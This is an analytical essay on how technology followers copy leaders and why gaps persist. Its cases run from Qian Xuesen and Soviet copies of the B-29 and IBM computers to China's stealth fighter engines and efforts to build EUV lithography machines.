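The United States made the opposite mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped establish the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Qian Xuesen dies at 98*. In 1950, the government accused him of having been a communist and took away his security clearance. He decided to return to China, but for five years the government would not let him leave. In 1955, it let him go in exchange for 11 American prisoners, according to the Linda Hall Library.

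Qian then led the development of China's Dongfeng missiles. Dan Kimball, a former US Navy secretary, called Qian's deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did", according to the Nuclear Museum.

An American intelligence briefing in 1998 alleged that Qian had taken Titan missile technology to China. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this is impossible, because the government awarded the first contract to develop the Titan after he had left. Five years without a clearance had probably made any secrets he knew less valuable, but he still knew how to design rockets and run a large project.

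One expert could not close the gap quickly. By Bostrom's dates, China deployed an intercontinental missile in 1971, 16 years after Qian's return and 12 years after the United States did. Qian's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the many other engineers he worked with and the extensive Soviet industrial aid China received in the 1950s.

### Soviet machines and training in China

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union supported the "156 Projects", large industrial complexes in China. It supplied modern machinery, and Soviet experts trained Chinese engineers, production supervisors and technicians. This aid allows a rare comparison between machines and know-how. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) tracked steel plants over more than four decades to see how long the effects lasted.

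Some plants received machinery and training, while others received only machinery. This was partly luck, because some projects ran late and the alliance between the two countries ended unexpectedly. The comparison is therefore fairer than if the government had given the best plants the most help, provided that the delays didn't mainly affect plants that were already in trouble.

Plants that received both machinery and training performed much better for a long time. According to the 2022 version of the study, plants that received only machinery improved briefly and then lost the advantage. The benefits also spread to other firms in the same industry and to firms that traded with the plants.

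Training probably helped the plants maintain and adapt their equipment as it aged. A machine built with the latest technology can raise output at once even if its operators don't fully understand it, but they don't learn how to build the next one by running it.

### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan's industrialisation in the late nineteenth century suggests that written knowledge can matter more than these cases imply. In less than 15 years, Japan went from exporting mostly unprocessed goods to specialising in manufactured exports, according to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024). Meanwhile, the government made a huge effort to translate technical knowledge into Japanese.

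Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, found across countries and colonies that industries with more to gain from the Industrial Revolution's written technical knowledge grew in importance where people could read it in their own language, but not elsewhere. This is the pattern we would expect if books mattered.

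In Japan, productivity grew faster in the industries that could use Western knowledge only after the government had made vast amounts of technical knowledge available in Japanese, Juhász and colleagues reported in 2024. An earlier version of *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* puts the threshold at the point when Japan had as much of this knowledge in writing as Germany had in 1870.

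Given the timing, the translations probably mattered. General reforms, such as better government or more schools, would not obviously favour the industries that had the most to learn from Western books. But Japan also bought foreign machines and hired foreign instructors, which could have helped those same industries. The study is therefore better evidence that Japan needed technical books than that the books were enough on their own.

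### When writing can replace people

The Japanese results are compatible with Collins's, because the technologies were at different stages. By the time the Japanese translated books about the Industrial Revolution, Western engineers had used many of its techniques for decades, long enough to learn which details mattered and write them down. The TEA laser was so new that one scientist told Collins he had four theories of how it worked, all contradicting one another.

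A textbook writer wants readers to succeed, while a scientist announcing an invention may only want credit for it. Readers need the knowledge and skill to apply what they read, and it helps if they can try again after failing. A mill can ruin some yarn while its workers learn, but a country with only enough plutonium for one bomb can't experiment as freely.

Any number of factories can use the same book at once. Slater, by contrast, could train only the workers around him, and the Huguenots' skills had not spread evenly across Prussia after a hundred years. Followers may therefore need experienced people most to build their first working example, and good manuals most to spread the technology through a whole industry.

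More detailed writing can reduce the need for visits. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western scientists could not repeat it for about 20 years, and succeeded only after visits between Moscow and Glasgow. The Russians' methods included hanging the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat. Collins suggests that small additions to published reports would make such results easier to reproduce.

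Published descriptions of the TEA laser also improved with time. A few years after the first announcement, one article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to follow the article, but first telephoned its authors to check the measurements. After the call, the laboratory switched from aluminium electrodes to graphite ones and hired an outside firm to make them.

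## What did the Soviet Union gain by copying Western technology?

Soviet engineers copying Western technology could seldom visit or telephone the people who had built it, as laboratories trying to build a TEA laser could. They worked mainly from captured or purchased machines, published manuals and whatever spies had obtained. Their best-known copies appeared about five to nine years after the originals.

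| Original | Soviet copy | Event compared | Original's date | Copy's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | Tu-4 | First flight | 1942 | 1947 | 5 years |
| V-2 missile | R-1 | Working missile | 1942 | 1948 | 6 years |
| IBM System/360 computers | Ryad-1 | Start of production | 1965 | 1972 | 7 years |
| IBM System/370 computers | Ryad-2 | Start of production | 1970–71 | About 1979 | 8–9 years |

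These lags include the years before the copying began. The copying itself could be much quicker, as it was with the Tu-4.

### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It also kept the aircraft, which it badly wanted. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft in the spring of 1945 but only about 32 serviceable four-engined bombers. The United States had refused to supply B-29s as military aid.

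The designer Andrei Tupolev was already working on a long-range bomber that he thought could fly farther and carry more than the B-29. But it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). In June 1945, Stalin cancelled it and gave Tupolev two years to copy the B-29. He demanded an exact copy because a change to one part could force changes to others and delay the project.

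Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept a second for reference and used the third for test flights. They measured, weighed and photographed every part and identified its materials. Tupolev then drew on 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes to reproduce over 100,000 components.

American manufacturers built the B-29 from aluminium sheet in inch-based thicknesses that Soviet mills could not produce. For each part, Soviet engineers had to calculate the strength it needed and choose a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet. Always choosing the thicker one would have made the aircraft too heavy. The prototype of the Soviet copy, the Tu-4, weighed only about 340 kg more than a B-29, a difference of less than 1%.

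To copy the American B-29 bomber as the Tu-4, Soviet industry had to learn to make new alloys, plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. The gun controls were among the hardest parts to copy. The B-29's crew sat in pressurised compartments and fired most of the guns by remote control, with analogue computers helping them aim. The Tu-4 differed from the B-29 in carrying Soviet cannon and using Soviet engines, though those engines descended from American designs that the country had earlier built under licence.

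The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. By then, American companies were testing jet bombers. The Tu-4 entered large-scale service in 1949, five years after the B-29. British jet fighter pilots had already prepared for it by practising attacks on B-29s.

Even an ageing design was useful to a country that had almost no heavy bombers. More than 270 Tu-4s were in service by 1950, and in October 1951 one made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union would have been unable to deliver nuclear weapons for many years.

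### Rockets and jet engines

The German V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. Germany tested it in 1942 and was mass-producing it by the end of 1944. After the war, Soviet engineers studied it in occupied Germany with help from German specialists. Chertok recalls in *Rockets and People* that the Soviets merged their scattered groups there into one organisation, the Institute Nordhausen, with Sergei Korolev as chief designer.

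By 1948, the Soviet Union had its own improved version of the V-2, the R-1. A year later it had the R-2, which flew further and was based on a different concept (Harrison 2000, *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*). Catching up with Germany was easier than catching up with the United States would have been, because Germany's defeat had ended its missile programme.

Historians have disagreed about how much of this success was due to German work. Soviet accounts stressed the country's own earlier rockets, while the Western historian Antony Sutton traced most Soviet machinery to Western designs. Both views are partly right. Soviet engineers had tested a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1933, two years after the Germans, and led the world in rocket artillery during the war, but none of their rockets came close to the V-2. In Harrison's view, the special German achievement was to show that a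 big long-range missile was possible.

Jet engines required metals that could withstand great heat and stress, which Soviet industry had trouble making. The first Soviet-designed turbojet did not appear until 1945, and it was used only for ground tests. After the war, the Soviet Union bought jet engines from the British company Rolls-Royce, copied them and used the copies to power the MiG-15 fighter. Buying the engines solved the hardest problem, and Soviet designers still designed the rest of the aircraft themselves.

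The K-13 air-to-air missile was a closer copy. Soviet engineers copied it from an American Sidewinder that Taiwan had fired at a Chinese aircraft and China had recovered unexploded. A small missile has far fewer parts than a bomber, so a single example was much more useful.

### Choosing to copy IBM

The Soviet Union was at first only slightly behind in computing. Its first computer that could store its own program started working in 1951, two years after the first British one and a year after the first American ones. But by the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). American manufacturers had replaced vacuum tubes with transistors by the early 1960s, while the transistorised version of the M-20, an important Soviet model, appeared only in late 1964.

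Goodman attributes much of the early lag to a lack of interest. Soviet users wanted computers mainly for scientific and engineering calculations, while American companies were discovering their use for payrolls, stock records and other office work. The Soviet armed forces could have demanded better machines, but computers were not a high priority for them.

In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. A customer could move to a larger model without rewriting its software. Soviet computers lacked this compatibility. Even the size of the byte, the basic group of binary digits in which a computer handles data, differed between machines. It had six digits on the BESM-6, the most powerful Soviet computer, and seven on the Minsk-32, compared with eight on the System/360.

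The main argument for copying IBM's family of compatible computers, rather than designing a Soviet one, was software. In September 1969, the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn told a state committee that Soviet software was at about the American level of 1960, a lag of about nine years, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*.

IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on programs for the System/360. To use them, the Soviet Union needed to copy only the computer's *architecture* (the instructions and data formats that programs rely on), not its circuits. The software was also easy to get, because IBM distributed it to thousands of customers around the world. Goodman argues that any serious attempt to withhold it would have harmed the United States more than the Soviet Union.

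A commission under Dorodnitsyn recommended the IBM architecture in January 1967, and the government made its final decision in December 1969. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that about ten years earlier, in roughly 1964, a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked a decision to follow IBM. If so, the planners had decided before IBM delivered its first System/360.

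The main alternative to copying IBM's System/360 in 1969 was to copy a different foreign computer. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Soviet Ural computers, wanted to use the British ICL System 4 or the German Siemens 4004. Both were similar to the System/360, but the Soviet Union could buy them and the manufacturers were willing to help. His opponents replied that work on the IBM design was well advanced and that IBM had better software. Rameev left the project after losing the argument.

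Levin, who led the preliminary design work, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that talks about British and German licences also failed, partly because the government did not provide the foreign currency in time.

Some Soviet designs survived. Factories kept making Ural computers until at least 1972, though probably fewer than 1,000 in all, and had built more than 150 BESM-6s by 1977. Work also continued on military and scientific computers, some of which drew on other American models. But Minsk, which built many of the country's smaller computers, never produced the new generation it had planned. Soviet and East European work on general-purpose computers came to focus almost entirely on the IBM-compatible machines.

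### Building the Ryad computers

The Soviet Union developed the new series, called Ryad ("row"), with five East European allies. By one official count, the project employed 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers. The smallest Soviet model was ready in 1971, but the factory made only a few before taking it back for redesign. Six models were on show in Moscow by May 1973, but the largest Soviet one went into production only in 1977. IBM had introduced the System/370 in 1970–71.

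American export restrictions made IBM's System/360 harder to copy. The leading Soviet institute did not get its own System/360 until 1971, when it installed a second-hand one. Before that, it sent programmers to East Germany to use an IBM computer. But the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that IBM's public and confidential technical documents helped the developers more than studying its machines did.

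Soviet engineers who copied the architecture of IBM's computers still had to invent a great deal. IBM's machines carried out each instruction as a series of small steps stored in *microcode*, which depended on the speed of IBM's circuits. The engineers apparently tried to use this code in their smallest model, which had different circuits, but the first machines failed and they had to write their own microcode.

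The larger ES-1050 had a different problem. Its designers followed Western articles praising circuit boards with many layers, and gave it boards with 12. American designers had become less enthusiastic because extra layers meant more defects, and they typically used no more than four for boards of this kind. Some ES-1050s worked barely or not at all for long periods after installation.

Adapting IBM's operating systems, the software that manages a computer's memory and other resources, took the Soviet Union about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Mansfield and his colleagues found that American firms copied a product in about 70% of the time it took to develop the original, so the Soviet Union saved less time here than a typical firm. This was partly a problem of morale, since young programmers found it tedious to translate someone else's work.

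The copied computers were still much better than what Soviet users had before. Users could now get disk storage, printers that handled letters as well as numbers, and standard programming languages. Goodman wrote that the Soviet bloc effectively had the second-largest computer company in the world.

But the Soviet Union had fewer computers than planned, and many users got little from them. It planned to have 35,000 Ryads in operation by 1980, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), but Goodman counted several thousand in 1979. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. One research institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and worked for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen.

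The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. In 1980 it forecast that the lag would grow to about 15 years, with the bloc using computers in the late 1980s that were comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Later events were broadly consistent with this forecast. Levin says in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Ryad computers could not support many users working at screens until 1985–87, when personal computers were already making such systems obsolete.

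Computers improve so quickly that lags like these mean large gaps in performance. If performance improved 25% a year, the leader's machines would be almost five times as good as those of a rival seven years behind, and 28 times as good as those of a rival 15 years behind.

### Microchips

Ryad computers also contained copied chips. The Soviet 155 series imitated the American 7400 series from Texas Instruments. The circuit diagrams published with early Ryad models were identical to the American ones, but the factories could not make chips that worked as well.

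One of the transistors in each circuit was slow to switch off. American manufacturers learned to fix this by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip. Soviet factories probably could not place the gold so precisely, so their engineers added another transistor to the circuit. This made the chip as fast as the basic American version, but Texas Instruments also sold a version that was almost twice as fast.

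The CIA inferred from these chips that the Soviet manufacturing process was similar to the American one of five to seven years earlier. The lag was longer in memory chips. IBM began replacing magnetic memory with chips in its large computers in 1971, and the CIA did not expect the Soviet Union to do so in the equivalent Ryad computers until late 1980.

East Germany's spies delivered a sample memory chip and manufacturing documents, but the country still struggled to make advanced memory chips. This was partly because engineers can see a chip's circuit under a microscope, but not the temperatures, chemicals and cleaning methods used to make it.

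### How copying can prolong a lag

Suppose a leader brings out a new generation of computers every six years. A follower waits a year to see whether each generation succeeds and then takes six years to copy it. The first copy appears seven years after the original, when the leader's next generation has already been on sale for a year. If the follower starts copying that one immediately, it will again finish seven years behind, and the lag will stay the same for as long as this pattern continues. If each copy takes seven years instead of six, the lag will grow by a year with every generation.

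To catch up, the follower would have to start designing a new generation before it had seen the leader's, and copying may not teach it how to do that. According to the CIA, Soviet programmers had made no significant improvements to IBM's system software, partly because they did not fully understand why IBM had structured it that way. Goodman thought the Soviet leadership had little choice but to see what the United States did before taking its next step.

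The need to run IBM's programs also discouraged Soviet engineers from developing their own designs. One example is *virtual memory*, which lets a program use disk storage almost as if it were the computer's main memory. Soviet or East German engineers could have added it to the first Ryads, but their version would not have worked with IBM's operating systems. They introduced it only in the second series and implemented it the way IBM had.

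Copying the B-29, by contrast, taught factories throughout the Soviet Union to make modern materials and electronics, and gave the country a new way to manage large projects. Tupolev had arranged for a senior official in each ministry to answer for late or faulty parts, and Korolev later used the same system in the space programme.

Tupolev's engineers also went on to design new bombers. The Tu-85 flew in January 1951 and had nearly twice the range of a B-29, but the government cancelled it in favour of the faster Tu-95. The Tu-16 jet bomber began replacing the Tu-4 in 1954.

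Soviet rocket engineers moved beyond copying even sooner, with the R-2. In 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. It could do this partly because it was behind in warhead design. Soviet nuclear warheads were bulky, so engineers built very powerful rockets to carry them, and those rockets could also lift satellites. The Americans spent longer making smaller warheads, and later struggled to lift heavy payloads into space.

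Compatibility explains much of the difference between these cases. The Tu-16 did not have to share parts with an American bomber, so Tupolev could use what he had learned from the B-29 and ignore the rest. The Ryads were valuable largely because they ran IBM's programs, so each new series had to follow IBM's latest machines to keep that advantage.

The copiers' experience probably mattered too. The Soviet Union had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s, and both Tupolev and Korolev had designed aircraft or rockets of their own before copying anyone else's. Harrison quotes the historian David Landes's remark that "good innovators make good imitators". In computing, though, several of the most experienced institutes preferred to continue with their own machines, and Levin says new graduates were decisive in adapting IBM's software.

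### Did copying IBM cause the lag?

The decision to copy IBM was controversial from the start, and Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* describes the political and personal struggles over it. Critics could argue that the Soviet Union had capable designers and gave up the chance to develop their ideas. Sergei Lebedev, whose institute had created the BESM-6, saw little value in compatibility between large and small computers. He expected them to solve different kinds of problems, so users would not need to move programs between them.

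Levin denies that the project was direct copying. In his view, it adopted an international standard and implemented it with original Soviet engineering. He adds that nobody in the Soviet Union had seriously tried to create the system software that users needed. He doubts that Rameev's alternative would have made much difference, since the British and German computers had nearly the same architecture and their manufacturers later fell further behind IBM.

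Levin helped lead the project and had a strong motive to defend it, but the lag clearly predated it. In 1969, before the first Ryad existed, Dorodnitsyn estimated that Soviet software was nine years behind, and Goodman independently describes an overwhelming American lead by the mid-1960s.

Copying may have lengthened the Soviet lag in computer hardware. Goodman considers the Soviet-designed Ural series of 1965 the counterpart of an IBM series from 1960–61, which suggests a lag of four or five years in that type of hardware. The CIA estimated a lag of seven years for the mid-1970s. The two estimates are not directly comparable, though, and the Ural computers were poorly suited to data processing and hard to program. Switching to the copied Ryad computers also gave Soviet users access to much better software, so the switch may have been worthwhile even if it lengthened the hardware lag.

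Japanese companies provide the best evidence that a follower could copy IBM without falling further behind. They also built computers compatible with IBM's, and Goodman calls them the most successful users of this strategy. They had to win customers from IBM, whereas a Soviet factory's most important target was the number of processors it produced, whether or not anyone could use them. The same factories would have had the same targets if they had built Soviet-designed computers instead.

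## Why do some gaps last despite determined efforts to close them?

Weak incentives may explain much of the Soviet lag in computing, but they less convincingly explain China's struggle to match American stealth fighters and Dutch chipmaking machines. Both projects have taken decades even though China has had plenty of money, close contact with foreign companies and strong political backing.

### Complexity as a barrier

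In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying a weapon saves time and money only if the follower can fairly easily build up the necessary factories, laboratories and skills, and if the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon becomes obsolete. Both conditions held for the great powers around 1900. Since then, in their view, weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder, even with the help of globalisation and hacking.

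A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35. Every added part may interfere with those already there. Five hundred parts form about 125,000 pairs, while 300,000 parts form 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

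A large number of parts also leaves less room for error. Suppose one faulty part is enough to ground an aircraft, and one part in 100,000 is faulty. An aircraft with 500 parts will almost always fly, but one with 300,000 parts will fly only 5% of the time. If only one part in a million were faulty, the larger aircraft would fly 74% of the time. Real aircraft have backup systems, so the example exaggerates, but it shows how a follower whose parts are nearly as good can end up with a much worse aircraft. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch (3 mm) can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

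Civilian industry has also become less useful for making weapons. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Military aircraft engines now require machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with submarines in the Cold War. A spy ring told it how the United States made quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union could make them only after it bought better machines in the early 1980s from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.

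The know-how is also spread over more people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a fraction of the group's knowledge. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States made a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s, kept few records, and later found that almost everyone who knew the process had left. Making it again took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

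### Dreadnoughts and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their theory by comparing two rising powers. In 1906, Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with so many big guns that it made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for only a little over a decade. Its naval leaders had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept working on older designs. They had also obstructed research on the steam turbines that made Dreadnought fast.

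Germany still matched Britain's new battleships within three to five years. By 1911, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp gave about as much protection as eight inches of British armour, and German long-range aiming equipment eventually surpassed Britain's. At Jutland in 1916, the two fleets each hit with a little over 2% of their shells, according to the figures Gilli and Gilli cite.

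China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s, with much more help than Germany had. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999, and it had bought or licensed aircraft technology from Russia and Israel. The J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judge that it was still inferior. Radar could detect it more easily from the sides and rear, its flight software had problems, and its engines could not sustain efficient supersonic flight.

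Engines were the most obvious weakness of China's combat aircraft. China spent about $22 billion on these engines between 2010 and 2015. The one intended for the J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers had not found the main cause. An earlier Chinese engine, for a copy of the Russian Su-27 fighter, reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27's own engine.

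Jet engines must be built very precisely because a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in one part can affect the whole system. Gilli and Gilli point out in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

The comparison with Germany has a weakness, though. Germany was already a leading industrial country in 1906, and its shipbuilders could draw on Krupp's steel and a chemical industry better than Britain's. China in the 1990s was poor, and its experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China may have struggled because it started so far behind, rather than because stealth fighters are so complex.

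Japan is a better test of that alternative. In 1905, most of its warships were British-made, but by the 1920s it could build ships as good as any navy's. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan was rich, led the world in several high technologies and had American help in developing a fighter, the F-2. Gilli and Gilli quote a judgement that the F-2 was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much. Poverty can't explain that result, but weaker motivation might, because Japan needed its own fighter much less than it had needed its own navy.

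Modern weapons also take longer to develop, whoever develops them. Britain designed and built Dreadnought in about two years, while the United States took about 20 to develop the F-22. Germany's lag of three to five years was therefore longer than Britain's development time, and China's lag of 12 years was shorter than America's. Development time, measured from the start of each project, is a better guide than the lag to how much copying helps. The J-20 took about 20 years to enter service, roughly as long as the F-22, whereas the firms in Mansfield's study copied products in about 70% of the original time.

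The evidence on cost is weaker. Gilli and Gilli say China saved only 14% to 20%, but the estimated prices they cite, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16% to 30%. The price of one aircraft is also a poor measure of how much copying saved in research, and lower Chinese wages would reduce that price anyway.

### Objections and later evidence

In their interview with Gady, Gilli and Gilli said that some production skills take long experience that determination cannot replace. This was their answer to the most common objection, that a sufficiently determined government will always catch up. They noted that China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s. They also doubted that 3D printing would help much, because a printer can make some components but not the most difficult ones, and the follower would still have to make all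 the parts work together.

Gady objected that China doesn't need to match American hardware. An anti-ship missile costs roughly a million dollars or less, and the newest American aircraft carrier more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli replied that China was also building carriers, fighters and attack submarines, so it evidently did not think missiles were enough. But China might want carriers for distant operations and still be able to keep American ships away from its coast with missiles. *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower*, an analysis published by the US Air Force's Air University, argues that unquestioned American superiority over China is ending or already over. That could be true even if every Chinese fighter were inferior to its American counterpart.

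Michael Horowitz, whose theory emphasises money and organisation, exchanged views with Gilli and Gilli in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Horowitz had earlier written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, whereas Gilli and Gilli think building the equipment is now a major obstacle too. Both could be right about different weapons. Navies knew how to build carriers long before they could operate them well, which fits Horowitz's view. Gilli and Gilli's view fits China's fighters better, since China had trained pilots long before it had a good fighter engine.

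Developments since 2019 support a moderate version of Gilli and Gilli's argument. China has built J-20 stealth fighters in large numbers and fitted newer ones with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. In 2025 it showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. With determination and money, China did eventually produce usable engines, but it took about four decades. Gilli and Gilli had claimed only that China couldn't catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, not that it was bound to fail.

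It is hard for outsiders to judge how much of the performance gap remains, because a fighter's visibility to radar, the quality of its software and the noise a submarine makes are all secret. These matter more than the number of aircraft or submarines. CNAS (2019), an American defence think tank, warned that China might match American military technology, though the Soviet Union never could, because China's technological abilities were growing as fast as its economy.

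### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmaking is a useful second case because more of the evidence is public. A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuits on a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these are *immersion* machines, which focus the light through a thin layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

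Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is very difficult to produce and control. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), EUV machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which creates plasma at 200,000 °C. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines must work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors take months to make. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019.

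A follower also has to copy ASML's suppliers. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and each machine has more than 100,000 components. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that ASML partly owns and that works only with ASML. ASML bought Cymer, which makes the light source, in 2013. Chinese companies can't buy an EUV machine and take it apart, because ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

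China has tried hard to get around these obstacles. The third phase of its main state chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. Since 2019, China has also offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses that start at $420,000 to $700,000. One veteran ASML engineer who joined the EUV project received an identity card with a false name and found former colleagues there also using false names.

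In December 2025, Reuters reported that the project had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The builders had salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart and putting them back together. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips, mainly because the team could not get mirrors and other optical parts as good as those from Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

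Two people with knowledge of the project said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without its former engineers. This fits earlier evidence that experienced people matter most for a first working example. But even with those engineers, the prototype's optics were much worse than ASML's.

China made further progress on EUV lithography in 2026 but did not close the gap with ASML. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), one Chinese research group had built an EUV light source with an output of about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source with 90% of its components made in China. The company said mass production was three to five years away, according to InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності*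 (2026). A light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Later that month, Jo (2026) still described the overall gap as wide in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

### How long the lithography gap might last

Forecasts of China's progress in EUV lithography differ partly because they are about different events. People close to the Shenzhen project were predicting when it would produce its first working chips. AI Futures Project asks when Chinese companies will use domestic EUV machines to make chips in large commercial quantities, and suggests the late 2030s as a starting estimate. It judges the Shenzhen prototype roughly equivalent to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years to produce advanced chips on a large scale. If China takes as long from 2025, it will reach that stage between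 2037 and 2039.

China may be faster than ASML because it can avoid ASML's mistakes, such as trying to make the light with xenon before switching to tin. If China needed only 70% of ASML's time, like the typical imitator in Mansfield's study, it would reach large-scale production between 2033 and 2035. AI could save more time by improving simulations and writing software, but much of the work consists of physical experiments. China also has worse suppliers and less experienced customers than ASML had. The Swiss bank UBS is more pessimistic and thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

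China is closer to catching up in the older technology. In July 2026, reports emerged that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) calls this mass production, but the plan was for only about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML supplies roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese machines still depend on Japanese components, and delays in getting those components have limited production.

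Chinese companies have made fairly advanced chips without domestic lithography machines. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that it had stockpiled from ASML before export restrictions took effect. A chipmaker can get finer circuits from a DUV machine by printing a layer in several steps instead of one, but each extra step adds cost and another chance of a defect.

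Defects are a bigger problem for large chips. Suppose 70% of a factory's phone chips have no defects. With the same process, only about 6% of chips with eight times the area would have none. Designers can make large chips that tolerate some defects, so the real difference is smaller. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make an advanced phone processor with DUV machines, but predicts that the same process will have too many failures for the much larger chips that AI data centres need. The lithography gap therefore limits Chinese AI developers much more than Chinese phone makers.

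### Gaps that closed

Other followers have overtaken the leaders in difficult technologies. South Korea's Samsung began making memory chips in the early 1980s with a design licensed from the American company Micron, and became the world's largest producer about a decade later. Chinese companies now make most of the world's solar panels and electric-car batteries, although other countries developed both technologies first. China bought high-speed trains from Japanese and European companies in the 2000s on condition that the sellers shared technology, and was running trains of its own design by 2017.

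The table compares these cases with the ones that lasted. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Interacting parts | Tolerance of error | Access to suppliers | Chances to learn from sales | Speed of the frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German battleships | Many | Fairly high | Good, mostly at home | Moderate, one navy | Fast | Matched in 3–5 years |
| Korean memory chips | Many | Low | Good | Worldwide | Very fast | Led after about 10 years |
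| Chinese solar panels | Few | High | Good | Worldwide | Moderate | Leads in production |
| Chinese car batteries | Few | Moderate | Good | Very large | Fast | Leads in production |
| Chinese high-speed trains | Many | Low | Good | Large home market | Slow | Own designs after 10–15 years |
| Chinese stealth fighters and engines | Very many | Very low | Limited | Small, mostly one air force | Slow | Behind for decades |
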